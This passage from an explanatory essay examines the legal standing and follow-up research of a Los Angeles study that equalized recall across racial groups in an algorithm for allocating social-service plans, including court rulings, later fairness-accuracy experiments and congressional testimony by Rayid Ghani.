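When the study appeared, the legal debate centered on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates, and the Court ruled that discarding the results was illegal discrimination. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his colleagues suggested that the ruling might also prohibit adjusting an algorithm's results by race. Rodolfa and colleagues cite several others who disagree, arguing that New Haven's mistake was taking back a benefit people had already earned.

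Pauline Kim develops this point in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. The firefighters in *Ricci* had spent time and money preparing for a test that the city had said it would use. Most algorithms rely on existing records, so nobody has prepared for them or counted on the result. People in Los Angeles did not know the list existed, so *Ricci* is a weak argument against changing it.

Kim's broader analysis is less favorable to R2D2. She argues that officials can pay attention to race without discriminating, for example by correcting biased data or by predicting a fairer outcome. But if they use race mechanically to reach a numerical goal, courts will probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Her clearest example of a method likely to be illegal is selecting people from each group in proportion to its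 share of the population. Equal recall differs because it depends on each group's need. But the algorithm still outputs a fixed number of places for each racial group, which closely resembles the quotas that she says particularly concern the Supreme Court.

The program's supportive purpose makes this problem worse. Kim thinks affirmative action law is a poor fit for criminal enforcement, which imposes punishments, because that law mostly concerns how to distribute opportunities and resources. R2D2 was distributing a scarce resource, which led Rodolfa and colleagues to judge fairness by recall but also makes their program more like a university with a limited number of places.

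### After *Students for Fair Admissions*

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The official summary of *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a 6–3 decision on congressional districts, repeats the test from that case. The Court had recognized "only two compelling interests" that can justify racial discrimination by a state: avoiding imminent danger in prisons and remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law. *Callais* added compliance with the Voting Rights Act, which the majority interpreted narrowly. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that letting race play "any part in government decisionmaking" departs from the rule in almost every other context.

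R2D2 wanted to distribute plans according to need and to reduce disparities in criminal justice, but neither aim is on the Court's list. The City Attorney's Office could try to show that particular illegal acts by the city had caused the gap in recall. But Kim points out that government agencies have good reason not to collect evidence of their own discrimination, because such evidence exposes them to lawsuits. Without it, race-specific cutoffs would very probably fail in court today.

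The ruling's limits are less clear. *What Did SFFA Ban?* (2024) argues that the majority opinion never defines what it prohibits. That uncertainty matters for subtler choices, such as which data to use in a model, but it offers little protection to an office that sets a separate cutoff for each race.

Federal policy has moved in the same direction. Justice Department rules used to bar organizations that received its funding from using methods with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. The rules also allowed those organizations to consider race to overcome such effects, which might have helped a city attorney justify balancing recall. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed these provisions in December 2025, arguing that they encouraged "racial balancing". The Department of Transportation then removed liability for unintended effects from its own rules.

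In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance for everyone who receives federal funds, including local governments. The law firm Skadden warned in *Attorney General Issues Memorandum on Unlawful Discrimination for Recipients of Federal Funds* (2025) that recipients could lose the money if they engage in practices the guidance identifies. Another law firm, Pillsbury, highlights a passage that treats even race-neutral criteria as illegal if an organization adopts them to advantage a particular group. On that view, an office could break the law by choosing a less accurate model because its recall was more even across groups. Rodolfa and colleagues had argued that this choice involves the same trade-off as setting separate cutoffs for each group, so an office willing to do one should not object to the other. The Justice Department also treats the two alike, but it rejects both.

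The guidance is the department's interpretation of the law, and courts may not accept all of it. In April 2026 the department made a similar argument when it moved to join a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department argues that Colorado violates the Constitution by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities.

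An office in R2D2's position could still lengthen the list for everyone. This would help more of the Hispanic people who return, but it would not make recall equal. The office could also improve its record matching. If missed links had pushed Hispanic people down the ranking, better matching would raise their recall and probably make the whole list more accurate, so the office could justify the work for accuracy alone.

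## How later studies and public testimony used the work

Adjusting the Los Angeles list lowered its precision by only two percentage points, but with a single list of 150 names, that small loss could easily have been luck. So Rodolfa and Ghani, now working with Hemank Lamba, tried the same adjustment in four other programs. They first posted the results in December 2020 as *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*.

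| Program | What the model predicts | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | A jail booking within 12 months | 500 | 12% | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | A violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Higher- and lower-income neighborhoods |
| Dropout prevention in San Salvador, El Salvador | A student not returning the next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students much older than their classmates, and other students |
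| Classroom fundraising on the website DonorsChoose | A teacher's request not fully funded within four months | 1,000 | 24% | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

The researchers had worked with government agencies on the first three programs. They made up the fourth, which would advise teachers whose DonorsChoose requests were likely to fail. They used this example because DonorsChoose had published its data, so other people could check the results.

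They trained many models on past cases, then used a later set of cases to choose the best model and decide how many places each group should get. They applied those numbers to a still later set, and repeated the process for five to ten later periods in each program.

Without the adjustment, recall was uneven everywhere. It was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people in Johnson County, and the gap in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced the gaps, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point on average. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but a real loss could go unnoticed with so few test periods, so the small size of the changes is more reassuring.

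The small loss of accuracy in Los Angeles was probably not a fluke. The gains in fairness also persisted on later cases. In Johnson County, recall had been 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the adjustment nearly closed that gap.

The four programs are not a random sample, however. The same small team built all the models with the same software, and it could have chosen from the more than 100 projects it had worked on. The lists were also long compared with the one in Los Angeles. In El Salvador, each year's data covered about 300,000 students, and about 75,000 of them would not return. The program's 10,000 places could reach up to 13% of that group, whereas a perfect list in Los Angeles would have reached 0.8% of its target group.

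The experiments also did not test whether anyone benefited. San Jose ran a four-month field trial in 2017 that confirmed the model's accuracy, but accurate predictions do not show that inspections made housing safer, either in general or for poorer tenants in particular.

The San Jose work also shows that the choice of fairness measure depends heavily on whose interests the researchers consider. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani treated inspections as help for tenants, so they compared recall. Two years earlier, Rodolfa, Ghani and their coauthors had given inspections that can end in fines as an example of a punitive use. A landlord would still see inspections as punitive, and equal recall gives little information about how often inspectors bother landlords who have done nothing wrong.

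### Other ways to close the gap

Separate cutoffs for each group are controversial, so it is useful to know whether another method works equally well. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) compared several alternatives on the same four programs.

The simplest way to try to make a model fairer is to remove race, or whichever characteristic is at issue, from the data. Officials and students often suggest this to the researchers. Doing so narrowed the gap between groups somewhat in El Salvador and on DonorsChoose, made no difference in San Jose, and made the Johnson County models slightly less fair. Other information in the data can usually stand in for much of what was removed, and including a person's group can sometimes make predictions for that group more accurate.

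The team also tried changing the mix of cases that the models learned from, for example by giving both groups equal numbers or making the outcome equally common in each. The results varied too much to predict which version would help. With one version, the DonorsChoose model selected no requests from the group it was supposed to protect.

Lamba and colleagues also tested a well-known method that builds fairness into training by selecting the most accurate model whose false negative rates are equal across groups. It barely narrowed the gap between groups in three programs and widened it in El Salvador. They attribute this to a mismatch in dividing lines rather than a flaw in the method. The method equalizes error rates at the model's own line between likely and unlikely cases, but a program with 500 places has to draw the line much higher, where the rates are not guaranteed to be equal.

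On DonorsChoose, choosing a fairer model from the many already trained could eliminate the gap in recall between groups only by losing nearly half the precision. In Johnson County, recall was still 27% higher for the favored group even after a large loss of precision, and in San Jose the gap did not shrink at all.

Separate cutoffs improved fairness in all four programs and eliminated the gap in most of them, with almost no loss of precision. The researchers also tried picking the best model for each group and merging the lists. This worked well with separate cutoffs, but in a preliminary test with one cutoff for everybody it improved neither fairness nor accuracy, so the gains evidently came from the separate cutoffs.

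These results weaken one of the arguments in the Los Angeles study. Rodolfa and colleagues had defended separate cutoffs by pointing out that an office makes the same kind of trade when it picks a less accurate model with more even recall. The trades may be the same in kind, but picking such a model can sacrifice far more accuracy than setting separate cutoffs. This is a problem for a public agency that cannot legally set a cutoff for each race, because choosing among models is one of its main remaining options. Agencies that want to balance recall by neighborhood income or school poverty, as in two of the four programs, face fewer legal obstacles.

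*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) provides independent support for adjusting a model after training it. The study compared more than 11,000 models on 11 prediction tasks. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model could match the best available combinations of accuracy and equal error rates. This is a much broader test than four programs, but it measured overall accuracy rather than precision on a short list.

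Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, look for a legal alternative to separate cutoffs for each group. They note that American law forbids separate cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, and that similar restrictions apply to lending. Their method uses one cutoff for everyone. It finds the cutoff that best balances missed cases, false alarms and differences in recall, and the cutoff that the budget allows, then uses the stricter one.

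The balancing has no effect when a tight budget determines the cutoff. This happened in more than 80% of the configurations that Singh and colleagues tested, and even the limit they call restrictive allowed a program to select a quarter of the population. R2D2 could select about one person in 2,800. Singh and colleagues' method would almost certainly have selected the 150 people with the highest scores, which is the list that Rodolfa and colleagues were trying to improve.

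### When equal recall becomes expensive

In all the programs that Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied, the models could find people in need reasonably well in every group. The researchers wrote that if the records contain much less information about one group, the initial gap between groups could be larger and closing it could reduce accuracy more.

In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove that the best unrestricted list can reach more people in need than the best fair list by a factor that has no upper limit.

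Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each group need help. The model can identify all 100 in group A but does no better than chance in group B, where each person it picks has a 10% chance of being in need. A program with 55 places could give them all to group A and help 55 people in need. Equal recall would require it to give five places to group A and 50 to group B, which would help an average of five people in need in each group, or ten in total. The program could therefore help 5.5 times as many people in need without the equal-recall requirement, and this ratio would be higher if need were rarer.

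Most people would probably reject that result, even if they strongly favored equal opportunity. The rule gives 50 of the 55 places to the group where they do the least good, because that group's recall can't otherwise match group A's.

Bachmat and Livni Navon suggest counting only the people in need whom the program could have reached if it had given every place to their group. In the example, it could have reached 55 people in group A but only five or six in group B. Reaching the same share of these people in each group would mean splitting the places about evenly and helping about 30 people in need. Group B would still have lower recall, but the model's poor predictions for that group would no longer eliminate most of the program's value.

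The Los Angeles records cannot have been nearly this lopsided, because balancing recall lost only three used plans out of 109. But another city with worse records for one group could lose many more, and officials should check before assuming that the loss would be small.

A short list does not guarantee a small loss of precision from a fairness adjustment. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani had suggested that scarcity keeps the loss small. When they varied the list length in Johnson County, they found practically the same precision with and without the adjustment at every length.

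In their experiments for *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) found that making selections fairer sometimes changed precision sharply when resources were scarce. A program that selects few people can replace only a few of them, so accuracy across the whole population can change only slightly. Precision can change more because it depends only on the people selected.

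In the Los Angeles study, replacing all 109 correct names with incorrect ones would have lowered overall recall by only 0.6 percentage points, from about 0.6% to zero, while precision would have fallen from 73% to zero. An official who heard only about the change in recall might conclude that the adjustment had done almost no harm, when it had made the program useless. The small loss that Rodolfa and colleagues reported is convincing partly because they measured it in precision.

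### Ghani's testimony to Congress

On February 12, 2020, two weeks after the conference that included the Los Angeles study, Ghani submitted testimony to a House task force on artificial intelligence for a hearing on bias in financial services. In *Equitable Algorithms*, Ghani (2020) cited the study to support two points.

One point was that a system can produce fair results even if its algorithm is biased. He called the Los Angeles work preliminary and said that, together with a tailored intervention, the system had the "potential to result in equitable criminal justice outcomes". That wording is careful, but it still goes further than the evidence, because Rodolfa and colleagues had balanced who was selected without measuring any outcomes of the plans.

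Ghani gave an example of how a system that selects people fairly can still widen a disparity. Suppose it picks people at risk of diabetes for a preventive treatment. If the treatment works much better for people with a certain genetic background, the gap in diabetes rates could grow. He also recommended that developers run a trial to show that a system achieves its intended outcomes before anyone deploys it. By that standard, the Los Angeles program still needed a trial.

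Ghani also said that people find it hard to agree on a definition of fairness in the abstract, and do better when they can compare real options and their trade-offs. The study supports this well, since the team had given the City Attorney's Office several lists to choose from. Ghani added that the people affected by a system should have the most important say in that discussion, but the discussions that Rodolfa and colleagues describe were with the prosecutors' office.

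He also gave the task force a short version of the team's decision tree for choosing a fairness measure. His example of a punitive decision was choosing whom to deny a loan, and his example of an assistive one was choosing whose loan to forgive.

In the loan example, the labels "false positive" and "false negative" matter less than they may seem to, because choosing whom to reject and choosing whom to approve are the same decision. Turning down a reliable borrower is a false positive if the lender sees itself as selecting people to reject, and a false negative if it sees itself as selecting people to approve. Either way, the lender should check how often it turns down reliable borrowers in each group. It probably could not copy the Los Angeles solution, given the restrictions on separate cutoffs in lending that Singh and colleagues describe.

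Ghani also urged regulators to collect data on race and gender where it was missing, because ignoring those characteristics does not make a system fair. A year later, Lamba and colleagues got mixed results from removing them, which supports his point.

In *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2023), written for a Senate committee hearing on September 14, Ghani no longer cites the Los Angeles study and does not distinguish between punitive and assistive uses. He wrote about how the government should buy AI systems, many of which come from outside vendors. He kept the idea that someone has to decide which mistakes are worse, and by how much, before anybody can build the system. He wanted agencies to make that decision while planning a purchase, with the people affected involved from the start, instead of leaving it to the vendor by default.

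Ghani recommended to the senators that agencies buy systems for specific purposes, partly to prevent misuse, because a system that does good in one setting may do harm in another. The Los Angeles model is a good example, because it finds people for social services but a prosecutor could just as easily use it to find people to treat more harshly.

### What other researchers took from the study

By June 2026, Crossref, a registry that tracks references between scholarly publications, had counted 31 works citing the Los Angeles study. Citation counts generally include self-citations, and Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani cited the study in both follow-up studies.

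*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), by Bell, Bynum and colleagues, who are independent of the Los Angeles team, cites the study as an example of deliberately giving a marginalized group more than an equal share of help. The description is accurate but covers only proportional recall, one of the two targets the researchers offered.

The 2020 follow-up study matters more to the argument of Bell and colleagues, who question the practical importance of the mathematical result behind the COMPAS dispute. They argue that in practice nobody needs error rates to be exactly equal across groups. If differences of a few percentage points are acceptable, many models can have similar precision, false positive rates and false negative rates for every group at once, even when base rates differ moderately. They also found that this is often easier when a program has fewer places, and they cite Rodolfa,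 Lamba and Ghani as evidence that the supposed conflict can be negligible in real programs.

Bell and colleagues misread why Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani used recall. The team preferred it because its ratios are more informative when places are scarce. In a footnote, Bell and colleagues instead attribute to the team the view that equal recall and equal false negative rates are equivalent for small populations. The two are equivalent for a population of any size, since one rate is 100% minus the other.

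The distinction matters for a program like the one in Los Angeles, where false negative rates would be nearly equal even if the list left out an entire racial group. False positive rates would be even closer, since only about 0.01% of the people who did not return were on the original list. If officials allowed differences of two percentage points, almost any list would meet both standards, including one that most people would consider plainly unfair. So in a program this small, being fair in several ways at once looks easy partly because these measures can no longer detect unfairness.
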